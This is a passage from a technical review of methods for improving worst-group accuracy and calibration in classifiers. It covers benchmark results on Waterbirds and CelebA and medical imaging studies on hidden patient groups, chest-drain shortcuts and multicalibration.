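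| Problem in the data | Balancing the last layer | Balancing the features |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| One class is rare | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| One attribute is rare | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| The test data contain attributes absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The third row is closest to the usual fairness problem, in which a demographic group is simply small, and changing the last layer made no difference in that case. On MIMIC-CXR, a chest X-ray dataset with this problem, the best of 16 alternatives to ordinary training beat it by only 0.1 percentage points. The large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are therefore weak evidence that the same methods would help a small ethnic or age group.

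Better features can raise worst-group accuracy more than a better correction can. With ordinary training and no group labels, one type of network had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% on Waterbirds after pretraining on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million, and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. But networks pretrained on large datasets to match images with captions often did worse than those with ordinary pretraining.

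### How labels enter through tuning

JTT doesn't use group labels in training, so the drop in its worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 70.0% to 48.3% comes entirely from choosing its settings without those labels. Balanced softmax, which corrects for rare classes and also ignores groups in training, fell from 83.3% to 69.6% for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues looked for a rule that could replace group labels in deciding when to stop training. For each training run, they compared the stopping points chosen by various rules with the one that had the best worst-group accuracy on the test data.

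| Rule for choosing the model | Average loss in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 2.4 points |
| Highest average of the class accuracies | 3.4 points |
| Highest overall AUROC | 6.7 points |
| Highest overall accuracy | 10.2 points |
| Lowest overall Brier score (8 datasets with two classes) | 11.5 points |
| Lowest overall ECE | 17.9 points |

Worst-class accuracy was the best rule on 10 of the 12 datasets. Its advantage over overall accuracy was largest on CheXpert, another set of chest X-rays, where using worst-class accuracy lost 0.4 points and using overall accuracy lost 30.9.

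The rule works less well when the worst group is a small part of its class. Blond men make up only about 6% of the blond faces in CelebA, so a model can do well on blond faces overall but badly on blond men. Using worst-class accuracy there lowered worst-group accuracy by 5.0 points on average, and by far more for some methods, including JTT.

Picking the model with the lowest ECE (bottom row) was the worst of the rules tried for worst-group accuracy, so good calibration can't be relied on to raise it. One likely reason is that a model early in training can have a low ECE by predicting the average rate for nearly every example.

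### Logit adjustment

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023), Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues argue that supposedly group-blind methods depend on group information both for tuning and in assuming that every combination of class and attribute occurs in the training data. If no training image shows a water bird on land, for example, JTT has no mistakes on such images to give more weight to. The researchers built a test in which some combinations were missing, and existing methods did no better on it than ordinary training.

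Their own method uses logit adjustment. Suppose first that the background $b$ is known. During training, the developer adds a bonus to the network's raw output $z_k$ for each class:

$$z_k(x) + \ln P(k \mid b)$$

Here $P(k \mid b)$ is the share of class $k$ among training images with that background. The bonus accounts for how common each bird is on each background, so the network only has to learn what the rest of the image adds. The developer drops the bonus when the model is in use.

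On land backgrounds, land birds outnumber water birds by 3,498 to 56, or 62.5 to 1. If a photograph with a land background has a 10% chance of showing a water bird, given the training mix, the odds are 1 to 9. Dropping the bonus multiplies those odds by 62.5, to 6.9 to 1, or an 87% chance, so the prediction changes from land bird to water bird.

To do this without knowing the background, Tsirigotis and colleagues pretrain a network without any labels and fit a simple classifier to its features. A simple classifier tends to pick up the easiest pattern, so its predictions can serve as a proxy for the hidden attribute. They use these predictions to set the bonus and to choose the model by its average accuracy across groups, where each group pairs a true class with a class predicted by the simple classifier. On their benchmarks, this was competitive with methods that used group labels for tuning.

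The experiments measured accuracy, but the method also directly affects calibration. The 87% probability is correct if both kinds of bird are equally common on land. If their frequencies match the training data, the correct probability is still 10%, so the 87% would be badly miscalibrated.

### Effects on precision and calibration

Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation on several datasets between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision (positive predictive value) for any class. On CelebA, for example, Group DRO, which uses group labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 89.0% but lowered worst-case precision from 76.4% to 61.5%. It correctly identified more blond men but also labeled more non-blond people as blond.

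They also report a negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and ECE, and describe it as another trade-off. Since a lower ECE is better, a negative correlation would actually be good news. Their detailed results go in both directions, as these figures for ordinary training and DFR without group labels show:

| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy | AUROC | Worst-case precision | ECE |
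|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 69.1% | 84.1% | 0.910 | 60.7% | 0.129 |
| Waterbirds, DFR | 89.0% | 92.2% | 0.968 | 78.3% | 0.069 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 57.6% | 95.0% | 0.984 | 76.3% | 0.029 |
| CelebA, DFR | 73.7% | 93.6% | 0.982 | 69.4% | 0.148 |
| CivilComments, ordinary | 63.2% | 85.4% | 0.898 | 57.6% | 0.078 |
| CivilComments, DFR | 64.4% | 80.7% | 0.869 | 47.6% | 0.204 |

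The pattern extends beyond DFR. On Waterbirds, all 16 alternatives to ordinary training had higher worst-group accuracy and lower ECE. On CelebA, all ten methods that raised worst-group accuracy by more than a point had a higher ECE, as did all seven such methods on CivilComments.

The test data probably explain much of this. In the Waterbirds test images, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a model that ignores the background gives the right probabilities. The CelebA test images are about as imbalanced as the training images, so a model that treats the groups or classes as balanced will overestimate the probability of the rare ones, as in the logit adjustment example.

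The AUROC figures suggest that the gains also came about in different ways. On Waterbirds, DFR got better at telling the birds apart, but on CelebA its overall ranking of the images hardly changed. Most of the CelebA improvement therefore probably came from moving borderline cases across the threshold, much as the hospital's lower threshold did. A developer could get some of that benefit by changing the threshold without changing the probabilities.

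ECE does not have to rise much. Balanced softmax had a worst-group accuracy of 69.6% on CelebA with an ECE of 0.046, about a third of DFR's. With two classes, a developer could also apply temperature scaling afterwards without changing any predicted class, though a single temperature can't correct a general tendency to overestimate one class. All these ECE figures are for all groups combined, so they don't show whether the probabilities for the worst-served group became more trustworthy.

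### Correcting a few directions

By 2026, methods without group labels matched the best labelled results on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. One of the strongest is MARLA, the last-layer correction that Gourabathina and colleagues propose. It looks for a small number of directions in the feature space where the original model's mistakes are concentrated:

1. Hold back 20% of the training data and record the probability $p$ that the original model gives to each example's true class.
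2. Weight each example by $e^{\gamma(1-p)}$. With $\gamma = 5$, an example with $p = 0.1$ counts 55 times as much as one with $p = 0.9$.
3. Find the $k$ directions along which the weighted examples vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the class scores that depends only on those directions.

If $h(x)$ is the list of features, $V$ holds the directions and $A$ is a small table of numbers to learn, the new scores are

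$$z_{\text{new}}(x) = z(x) + A^\top V^\top h(x)$$

Without group labels, and with settings chosen by worst-class accuracy, worst-group accuracy was 90.1% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. The gain on CelebA left overall accuracy at 95.2%, about the same as with ordinary training. The limit on directions appears to matter, since retraining the whole last layer with the same weights reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 82.0%.

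On CivilComments, they report worst-group accuracy of 71.6% for MARLA and 63.2% for ordinary training. This comparison is doubtful because the two figures may come from different versions of the test. Overall accuracy was 91.4% for MARLA and 85.4% for ordinary training, but in another of their experiments ordinary training reached 92.3% overall and 48.0% on the worst group.

Gourabathina and colleagues also study what happens when developers know only some of the groups. They prove that, for at least one choice of omitted group, either ordinary training is already best for the remaining groups, or some model that is best for the remaining groups serves the omitted group worse than ordinary training does. With two groups, this follows because ordinary training already has the lowest average loss, so if training for the second group alone lowers that group's loss, the first group's loss must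 rise.

To test this, they revealed one attribute for tuning and measured worst-group accuracy over a longer list of groups. MARLA had the highest accuracy in six of nine settings. Some of these leads were smaller than the variation between runs, such as 92.6% against 91.7% on a registry of heart patients where age was the revealed attribute.

| Dataset and known attribute | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DFR | MARLA |
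|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, mentions of Black people | 48.0% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| CivilComments, mentions of LGBTQ people | 48.0% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 66.8% |
| CivilComments, mentions of Muslims | 48.0% | 63.3% | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| CheXpert, race | 41.7% | 69.6% | 63.9% | 73.4% |
| CheXpert, gender | 41.7% | 70.0% | 63.4% | 73.3% |

Group DRO still did much better than ordinary training in all five of these settings, so the harm that the theorem allows did not appear. This may be partly because the known and omitted groups shared the same problem, such as a rare class. Other methods did fail; for example, AFR fell to 38.1% on CivilComments, ten points below ordinary training, when only mentions of Black people were known.

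The main results include no measure of calibration, though MARLA uses the original model's probabilities to determine which examples matter. Gourabathina and colleagues distorted those probabilities by temperature scaling and found little loss of performance. They acknowledge that other kinds of miscalibration could still impair the method. For example, if the model is confidently wrong about noisy labels, the correction would shift towards the noise.

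### When the minority group has eight examples

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five corrections under harsher conditions. In eight of their nine settings, the smallest group had 8 images for training and about 2 for validation, while the ninth used a medical dataset with larger groups. They tried to repair models that had already learned the shortcut.

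Four of the methods, Group DRO, DFR, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, used true group labels. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the features, and RR-ClArC penalises the model for relying on that direction. The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, the model was relying on something irrelevant, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original class.

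| Method | Group labels? | Average worst-group accuracy over nine settings |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | no | 22% |
| DFR | yes | 36% |
| P-ClArC | yes | 48% |
| Group DRO | yes | 48% |
| RR-ClArC | yes | 61% |
| CFKD | no, but needs an unbiased teacher | 63% |

The teacher in these experiments was a model trained on equal numbers of images from every group, so building it required group information. In practice, the teacher would be a human expert. CFKD's result is therefore evidence that expert feedback can replace group labels, but not that a developer can do without both. The comparison also puts DFR at a disadvantage, because it had to reuse images that the original model had trained on.

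Tuning was unreliable even with perfect labels. With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it can't distinguish a setting that gets 60% of the group right from one that gets 80%.

Delzer and Bender also tried to infer the groups. They used a tool that clusters images by which of their parts influenced the prediction, and it gave usable labels in only five of the nine settings. It failed on CelebA when the hidden attribute was gender. In one setting with tissue images, Group DRO reached 75.6% with true labels but 38.6% with inferred ones, compared with 42.1% before any correction, so wrong group labels can be worse than none. They judged every method by accuracy and did not measure calibration.

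### A repair that targets the wrong group

The most negative of the 2026 results comes from Mansouri's audit, which measures how much task information remains after removing everything the background could explain. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's signal for the bird and its signal for the background, the remaining share is $1-\rho^2$, or 19% when $\rho = 0.9$.

The measure found a real weakness, since accuracy on images of water birds on water fell by more than half when the background changed. But this group also had the lowest accuracy of those the audit considered, so the simpler check of comparing accuracy across groups would have found it too.

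Mansouri then tried to find and repair a weak group without group labels, using small models with only the last layer trained on fixed features. The search used a separate image model to estimate how land-like or water-like each photograph was. One repair reduced the loss on the group it found, another raised the remaining information, and a third was meant to do both. Each had to keep overall accuracy and the accuracy of each class within two points of the original.

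| Method | Group labels? | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Further ordinary training | no | 57.3% |
| Lower the loss | no | 56.9% |
| Raise the information | no | 57.3% |
| Both | no | 56.7% |
| Group DRO | yes | 64.8% |

None of the group-blind repairs helped. The second repair left the model unchanged in all five runs, because no candidate within the accuracy limits did better on the chosen measure. The repairs probably failed because the search picked out a group on which the model was already 98.8% accurate. When Mansouri repeated the search after the repairs, about 97% of the examples it found were land birds on land, the largest and best-served group. This is strong evidence against this way of finding hidden groups, but only weak evidence about methods that start from the model's mistakes. One such method, JTT, also failed to help on similar fixed features, scoring 54.1% compared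 with 55.7% for ordinary training.

In a follow-up, choosing the strength of the information penalty without group labels raised overall accuracy by 2.1 points but cut worst-group accuracy by 12.6, from 55.7% to 43.1%. The procedure considered only models whose validation log-loss was close to the lowest, and in every run it chose the one with the lowest. Using group labels to choose among the same models gave a worst-group accuracy of 44.2%, so the labels could hardly help once the log-loss rule had excluded the better candidates. Yang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale, where choosing by log-loss lowered worst-group accuracy by 9.8 points on average.

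Mansouri fits a temperature to the models and reports log-loss, which reflects both calibration and how well the models tell cases apart. The repair results do not include a separate calibration error for the worst-served group.

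## Medical imaging experiments: hidden patient groups and misleading image features

Most of the retraining methods tested on benchmarks aim to improve accuracy, and their effect on calibration varied. Medical imaging researchers have more reason to measure calibration, because a doctor may weigh a model's probability against symptoms and other tests. Their experiments also show, as benchmarks rarely do, that a group's disease rate in the data can be misleading, which makes a correction that reproduces it misleading too.

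### Training for calibration without group labels

Shui, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Calibration Bias Without Fixed Attribute Grouping for Improved Fairness*, propose Cluster-Focal, a group-blind method that targets calibration directly. It isn't a post-hoc correction, because it trains a complete second model:

1. Train a first model in the ordinary way. For each training image, take the difference between the model's confidence in its chosen class and the result, which is 1 if the class is right and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer at 95% confidence has a gap of 0.05, and a wrong answer at 80% confidence has a gap of 0.8. Sort the images into four clusters by the size of this gap.
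2. Train a second model with a group-wise focal loss, which gives every cluster the same total weight and discourages extreme confidence.

If $p$ is the probability that the second model gives to an image's true class, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{\text{cluster } k}\bigl[-(1-p)^{\gamma} \ln p\,\bigr]$$

with $K=4$ clusters and $\gamma=3$. Suppose the confident mistakes form a cluster with 5% of the images. They get a quarter of the weight, so each one counts five times as much as it would in ordinary training. The factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ removes most of the reward for being very sure. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the ordinary loss by 0.095, but it lowers the focal loss by only 0.0001.

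Shui and colleagues tested the method on HAM10000, a public collection of 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven classes. They measured prediction by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the result over the classes. They measured calibration by ECE with the same number of cases in each bin. The table gives the worst group's result on each measure, with patients divided at age 60 or by sex. ARL and EIIL are other methods that train without group labels.

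| Method | F1, by age | Calibration error, by age | F1, by sex | Calibration error, by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.654 | 0.204 | 0.629 | 0.130 |
| JTT | 0.675 | 0.204 | 0.651 | 0.108 |
| ARL | 0.653 | 0.202 | 0.620 | 0.142 |
| EIIL | 0.656 | 0.179 | 0.621 | 0.143 |
| Cluster-Focal | 0.677 | 0.072 | 0.630 | 0.056 |

Cluster-Focal cut the worst group's calibration error by more than half in both cases without lowering that group's F1. The paper's text describes a 2% loss in performance by sex, which these figures don't support. The worst-served group also depended on the measure. Under ordinary training, older patients had a higher F1 than younger ones (0.708 compared with 0.654) but more than twice the calibration error. A developer who checked only F1 would have focused on younger patients and overlooked the older patients' worse calibration.

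The other dataset held MRI scans from 602 people with multiple sclerosis, and the model had to predict whether new or growing lesions would appear within two years. The hardest group was defined by lesion volume rather than a demographic trait. With ordinary training, the model had an F1 of 0.511 and a calibration error of 0.262 for patients whose existing lesions took up 2 ml or less, compared with 0.836 and 0.169 for the rest. Shui and colleagues report that Cluster-Focal had the lowest worst-group calibration error whether they divided patients by age, sex or either of two features of the scan. When they divided patients by sex, its predictive performance was about 2% lower than that of ordinary training.

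They also tried using the true patient groups instead of the clusters, and concluded that the clusters were needed to improve calibration without hurting prediction. This is plausible, since an age group contains both well-calibrated and badly calibrated images, while the clusters isolate the confident mistakes.

However, the comparison has an important gap because none of the rival methods in the table includes a recalibration step. Cluster-Focal lowered the calibration error for all HAM10000 patients from 0.121 to 0.047, so much of the miscalibration was not specific to the worst group, and a single temperature might have fixed part of it with almost no extra computation. The results are good evidence that group-blind training can improve the worst group's calibration, but they don't establish that it beats score-only calibration.

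### Apparent gaps in small groups

Worst-group calibration errors are also easy to misread because the ECE is biased upwards in small samples. Suppose a model correctly gives 25 patients a 50% chance of disease. The observed rate among them has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so it differs from the predicted rate by about 8 points on average, even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With 400 patients, the average difference is 2 points. The ECE uses absolute differences, so averaging over bins doesn't cancel them.

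Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) show in *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis* that unequal test group sizes can create the appearance of a fairness problem. They trained a skin cancer classifier on a Brazilian dataset with about 20 times as many light-skinned as dark-skinned cases. The classifier distinguished malignant from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, but several calibration measures looked significantly worse for dark-skinned patients. These differences disappeared when they cut the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one.

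A smaller sample also makes real differences harder to detect, so they repeated the test on synthetic data with known true probabilities. A perfectly calibrated model still had a higher ECE on 10% of the test cases than on all of them. The bias mattered less when the model was badly calibrated, so it is most troublesome after calibration has been corrected successfully. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (2026) reports the same pattern and offers adjustments that generally reduce the bias.

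This bias can't explain Cluster-Focal's improvement, because the division of patients was the same for every method. If anything, the bias makes the improvement look slightly smaller. It gives more reason to doubt comparisons between a large group and a small one.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Cluster-Focal looks for training cases where the model is confidently wrong. It can miss a shortcut, because a shortcut makes the model right on most training cases. The standard medical example is the chest drain, from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019).

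A radiologist reviewed the errors of a model for detecting collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was present. AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without, but the overall figure was still 0.87 because 80% of the cases had a drain. The gap matters because a drain is a treatment, and a collapsed lung is usually harmless once treated but can be fatal if it is not.

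Nobody had recorded this group, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues partly identified it by clustering the sick patients by the model's features. In the cluster with more errors, 17% of cases had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with fewer errors. The same procedure barely separated the known subtypes in a set of bone X-rays, so clustering is useful but unreliable for finding hidden groups.

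A performance gap between recorded groups can also come from a hidden difference between them. Earlier studies found that models detected collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) traced much of this gap to drains. In CheXpert, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 14.7% of the women. The model's AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on an ordinary test set, but not on one where men and women had drains equally often. Differences in other illnesses may also have contributed. Calibrating the model separately for men and women would not have addressed these underlying causes.

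### Why separate calibration keeps the shortcut

Calibrating predictions separately for patients with and without drains doesn't remove the shortcut, as Kina and Petersen (2026) explain in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*. Suppose half the patients in a dataset have a collapsed lung, and 75% of the sick patients have a drain but only 25% of the healthy ones do. Then 75% of the patients with a drain are sick, compared with 25% of those without one.

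Calibration within each group requires the scores to average 0.75 for patients with a drain and 0.25 for the rest. If an X-ray is too blurred to show anything except whether there is a drain, the correct score is 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. An oracle that achieves perfect calibration within each group therefore keeps the shortcut in full. It may not change the model at all, because ordinary training already tends towards calibration within groups that are visible in the image.

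These scores are correct for new patients who resemble the dataset, but not when drains are no longer associated with disease. Kina and Petersen tested one of their models on a set where drains were equally common among sick and healthy patients. The model overestimated the risk for patients with drains and underestimated it for those without.

### Moving each group to a common disease rate

Their remedy is to calibrate each group as if both had the same disease rate. Let $\pi_g$ be the rate in group $g$, $\pi^*$ the common rate, and $r$ a score that is calibrated for the group. The adjusted score is

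$$f(r) = \frac{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\,r}{\dfrac{\pi^*}{\pi_g}\,r + \dfrac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi_g}\,(1-r)}$$

For a patient with a drain, $\pi_g$ is 0.75. If the common rate is 0.5 and the score is 0.75, the numerator is $\frac{0.5}{0.75} \times 0.75 = 0.5$. The other term in the denominator is $\frac{0.5}{0.25} \times 0.25 = 0.5$, so the new score is 0.5. A patient without a drain who scored 0.25 also moves to 0.5, so the blurred X-ray now gets the same score with or without a drain.

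In terms of odds, the formula divides by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies by 3 for those without. Four imaginary patients show the effect on ranking:

| Patient | Original score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, with drain | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Healthy, with drain | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Sick, no drain | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Healthy, no drain | 0.20 | 0.43 |

The model originally ranked the healthy patient with a drain above the sick patient without one. After the adjustment, both sick patients rank above both healthy ones. The order within each group hasn't changed.

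In the experiments, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate beta calibration map to each group, weighting the cases so that sick and healthy patients counted equally. With enough data, this has the same effect as calibrating each group normally and then applying the formula. They built training and validation sets in which 75% of sick patients had a drain and 75% of healthy patients didn't. This shortcut is stronger than the one Olesen and colleagues found in CheXpert, where about half of the sick patients had a drain.

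The test sets contained equal numbers of all four kinds of patient. One AUROC covered the cases that fit the shortcut, which were sick patients with drains and healthy patients without them. Another covered the cases that contradict it, which were sick patients without drains and healthy patients with them. In the table, DenseNet is an image network that the researchers trained in full. MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight are large pretrained medical models. The researchers kept their features fixed and trained only a small classifier on top. SIIM-ACR is a second X-ray dataset.

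| Dataset and model | AUROC on cases that fit the shortcut | AUROC on cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, DenseNet | 0.995 → 0.73 | 0.23 → 0.73 |
| CheXpert, MedSigLIP | 0.89 → 0.76 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| CheXpert, MedImageInsight | 0.90 → 0.73 | 0.64 → 0.89 |
| SIIM-ACR, DenseNet | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.50 → 0.73 |

The first model usually ranked a healthy patient with a drain above a sick patient without one, so its AUROC of 0.23 was far worse than guessing. The correction raised this to 0.73 without any retraining, but it lowered AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 on the cases where the drain had pointed to the correct answer.

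Both AUROCs compare positives from one group with negatives from the other, so separate maps can change them without improving the ranking within either group. The result still supports Kina and Petersen's claim that the DenseNet had learned something about collapsed lungs besides drains. If it had learned only about drains, no reordering of the groups could have produced 0.73 in both comparisons.

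After the correction, the two pretrained models had higher AUROC on cases that contradict the shortcut than on cases that fit it. The correction may have gone too far, so that a drain lowered the predicted chance of a collapsed lung. Alternatively, collapsed lungs may be harder to see once a drain has started to re-expand them. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

Kina and Petersen also compared their method with Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains the last layer and reached AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.45 on CheXpert with the DenseNet. The CheXpert test set has only 100 images, so each AUROC depends on 25 sick and 25 healthy patients. An AUROC of 0.73 therefore has a standard error of about 0.07. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be chance, but smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

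The drain labels add further uncertainty. CheXpert doesn't record drains, so Kina and Petersen trained a model to detect them and kept only the X-rays with the most extreme scores. The model had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images. Such predicted labels can be wrong. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, examined five images from public X-ray datasets and found that a different labelling model had missed a visible drain in three of them, though five images are too few to estimate an error rate.

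The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, because the two groups have different maps. This is less of a problem for drains than for ethnicity, since anyone who can read an X-ray can usually see a drain. Kina and Petersen offer an alternative that needs drain labels only in training. It penalises the model when, among patients with the same diagnosis, the average score differs between those with and without a drain. With MedImageInsight it did slightly better than the post-hoc correction, reaching 0.77 and 0.89. Neither result includes a calibration error, so the experiments show better ranking across groups but don't show whether the adjusted probabilities are accurate.

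### When a group's disease rate is the wrong target

An oracle takes each group's disease rate from the calibration data. For drains, that rate depends on how the data were collected, specifically the mix of X-rays taken before and after treatment. If an emergency department used the system on untreated patients, half of whom had a collapsed lung, none of them would have a drain. An oracle fitted to the old data would therefore give a patient with a blurred X-ray a 25% chance of disease, when the correct figure is 50%.

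Differences between age groups, by contrast, are usually informative. If a cancer is twice as common in older patients, and will remain so among the patients the system sees next year, adjusting both age groups to a common rate discards that information and underestimates the risk for older patients. Kina and Petersen suggest that calibrating to a common rate may be a better aim for fairness in general, but leave the implications to future work.

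If doctors are going to read the scores as probabilities, the scores also have to be adjusted to the clinic's disease rate after the rates are equalised. The choice of common rate doesn't affect the ranking, but it changes every probability. A score of 0.75 at a common rate of 50% corresponds to 0.25 in a clinic where 10% of patients are sick. To make this adjustment, the clinic has to know its own disease rate and whether it differs between the groups. The ideal is still calibration within each group, but at the disease rates of the patients the system will be used on. No amount of calibration data from the old population can reveal those rates, so someone has to know how the hospital collected the data.

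A recorded rate can also be wrong because doctors missed cases. If 40% of a group is sick but a quarter of the cases go undiagnosed, the records show 30%, and an oracle will reproduce that rate. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers relabelled 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy in the training data, then tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy didn't fall significantly where group membership was harder to predict from the images (an AUROC below 0.9). As the groups became easier to tell apart, the underdiagnosed group lost more accuracy.

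Information that reveals a patient's group usually helps a model, but it does harm when only that group's labels are wrong, because it lets the model learn the error. When the model can't distinguish the groups, correct labels from everyone else partly protect the underdiagnosed patients.

Errors in the data used for a post-hoc step can do as much damage. Stanley, Mehta and Roschewitz (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, simulated wrong labels for one group in a set of mammograms that a model had to classify by breast density. The true positive rate in that group was 0.898 when they chose the model's threshold on correctly labelled validation data, but 0.518 when the validation labels had the same errors as the training labels. The rate dropped even though the affected group was the majority and had plenty of data.

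CALIN, a method for chatbots that can read images, relies on an even stronger assumption about rates. In *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness*, Shen, Szeto and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, questions without supplying an image, such as whether "an arbitrary fundus of a male" (an image of the back of the eye) shows glaucoma. CALIN rescales the model's answers so that the answer to the question without an image is 50% for every group. It needs each patient's group but no calibration set.

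On HAM10000, correcting each group separately in this way lowered the ECE from 0.237 to 0.141 but cut accuracy from 75% to 65%. Shen and colleagues attribute this to unstable estimates, and pull each group's correction towards one for the whole population when the two differ greatly. That restored the accuracy and lowered the ECE to 0.027. However, the 50% starting point comes from the prompt rather than from patient data, and may not suit a hospital where one group really is sicker.

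### Inferring groups from partial records

Kina and Petersen's correction requires a group label for each patient, and many imaging systems don't hold one. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, use a small set of labelled patients to infer groups for everyone else. Their method, CAPRA, works with several attributes at once, such as age band, sex, camera type and image quality:

1. Use a separate model for each attribute to predict it from the image.
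2. Calibrate those predictions on the patients whose attributes are known, so that "70% likely to be over 65" is right about 70% of the time.
3. Give each attribute a weight that rises with how well the images predict it and with how much the disease model's performance varies across it.
4. Retrain the last parts of the disease model, with more weight on patients who probably belong to badly served groups.

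CAPRA therefore calibrates the predictions of group membership, not the predictions of disease. It isn't fully group-blind, because fitting it takes some group labels, but it needs none in use. A developer can also pass the inferred groups to another training method instead of taking the last step. Li and colleagues tested this with five methods on BRSET (photographs of the retina), HAM10000 and CheXpert. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset. The table shows three of the methods. DPE combines several classifiers that learn different patterns.

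| Method | BRSET | HAM10000 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 60.3% → 73.2% | 27.6% → 41.0% | 61.5% → 66.9% |
| DPE | 66.9% → 79.0% | 39.1% → 49.4% | 69.6% → 71.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 65.7% → 70.4% | 26.8% → 28.0% | 77.7% → 74.5% |

The exception was Deep Feature Reweighting on CheXpert, which had the best worst-group accuracy on that dataset without CAPRA. Adding CAPRA also lowered its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, from 89.5% to 81.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that CAPRA adds little when a method already captures the main group structure.

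On BRSET, most of the improvement came as the share of patients with labelled attributes rose from 2% to 5%, and more labels then made little difference. This is promising for a hospital that could survey a few patients but not all, though the share needed may differ elsewhere.

Age had the largest gap on BRSET, and the lesion's position on the body had the largest gap on HAM10000. A developer who had checked only sex would have missed both. But CAPRA can only examine attributes that someone has labeled for at least a few patients, so it would not have found the chest drains unless drains were among them.

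The inferred groups matched the true groups for the main attribute in 83% of cases on BRSET and 71% on CheXpert. These errors matter less when the groups only guide training than they would if each patient's probability depended on a group-specific map. Li and colleagues measured accuracy and related scores but did not report whether the disease probabilities became better calibrated for the groups whose scores improved.

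## Experiments on how many labelled examples per-group calibration needs

A hospital that surveys some of its patients for group labels may get only a few dozen from its smallest group. If half the people in that group with a given score are sick, the observed rate among 50 of them has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A separate calibration map for the group that moves a prediction from 50% to 57% may therefore be correcting an error or fitting noise.

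The same noise inflates the ECE in small groups, as the skin cancer tests showed, which also makes it hard to check whether the correction worked. Among five people who each have a 50% chance of disease, the observed rate differs from 50% by 19 points on average. The gaps are smaller for scores near 0 or 1, but if 50 people are spread evenly over ten score bins, with five people in each, a perfectly calibrated model still has an average ECE of about 0.15, compared with 0.014 for 5,000 people. Taking the worst group inflates the ECE further, since the highest value among twenty perfectly calibrated groups of 50 averages about 0.21.

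Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure that accounts for group size. For each group, they find the range of scores with the largest total gap between predictions and outcomes, and divide that gap by the size of the group. They give less weight to groups in which chance alone would produce large gaps. A group with 1% of the population and a typical spread of scores gets a weight of one tenth, so a 10-point error counts as 1 point. Without these weights, worst-group estimates were mainly noise. The weighting is better suited to finding evidence of miscalibration than to judging harm, because a real 10-point error matters as much to a patient in a small group as to one in a large group.

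### When multicalibration helps

Multicalibration spreads the calibration data over many groups at once, repeatedly correcting whichever listed group and score range has the largest calibration error. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran it more than 45,000 times on nine datasets in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* Over 40,000 of these runs used tabular data, such as census and loan records, and the rest used images or text. Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, each with at least 0.5% of the data.

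They tested the original algorithm by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and a newer family of algorithms, with many settings for each. They also varied the share of training data held back for the correction from 5% to 100%. Their main measure was the worst group's calibration error, using a version of the ECE that smooths instead of binning. The table shows the results on MEPS, a US survey dataset, where the task is to predict medical visits.

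| Starting model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Newer multicalibration | Original multicalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.076 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 0.090 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.101 | 0.104 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 0.155 | 0.104 |
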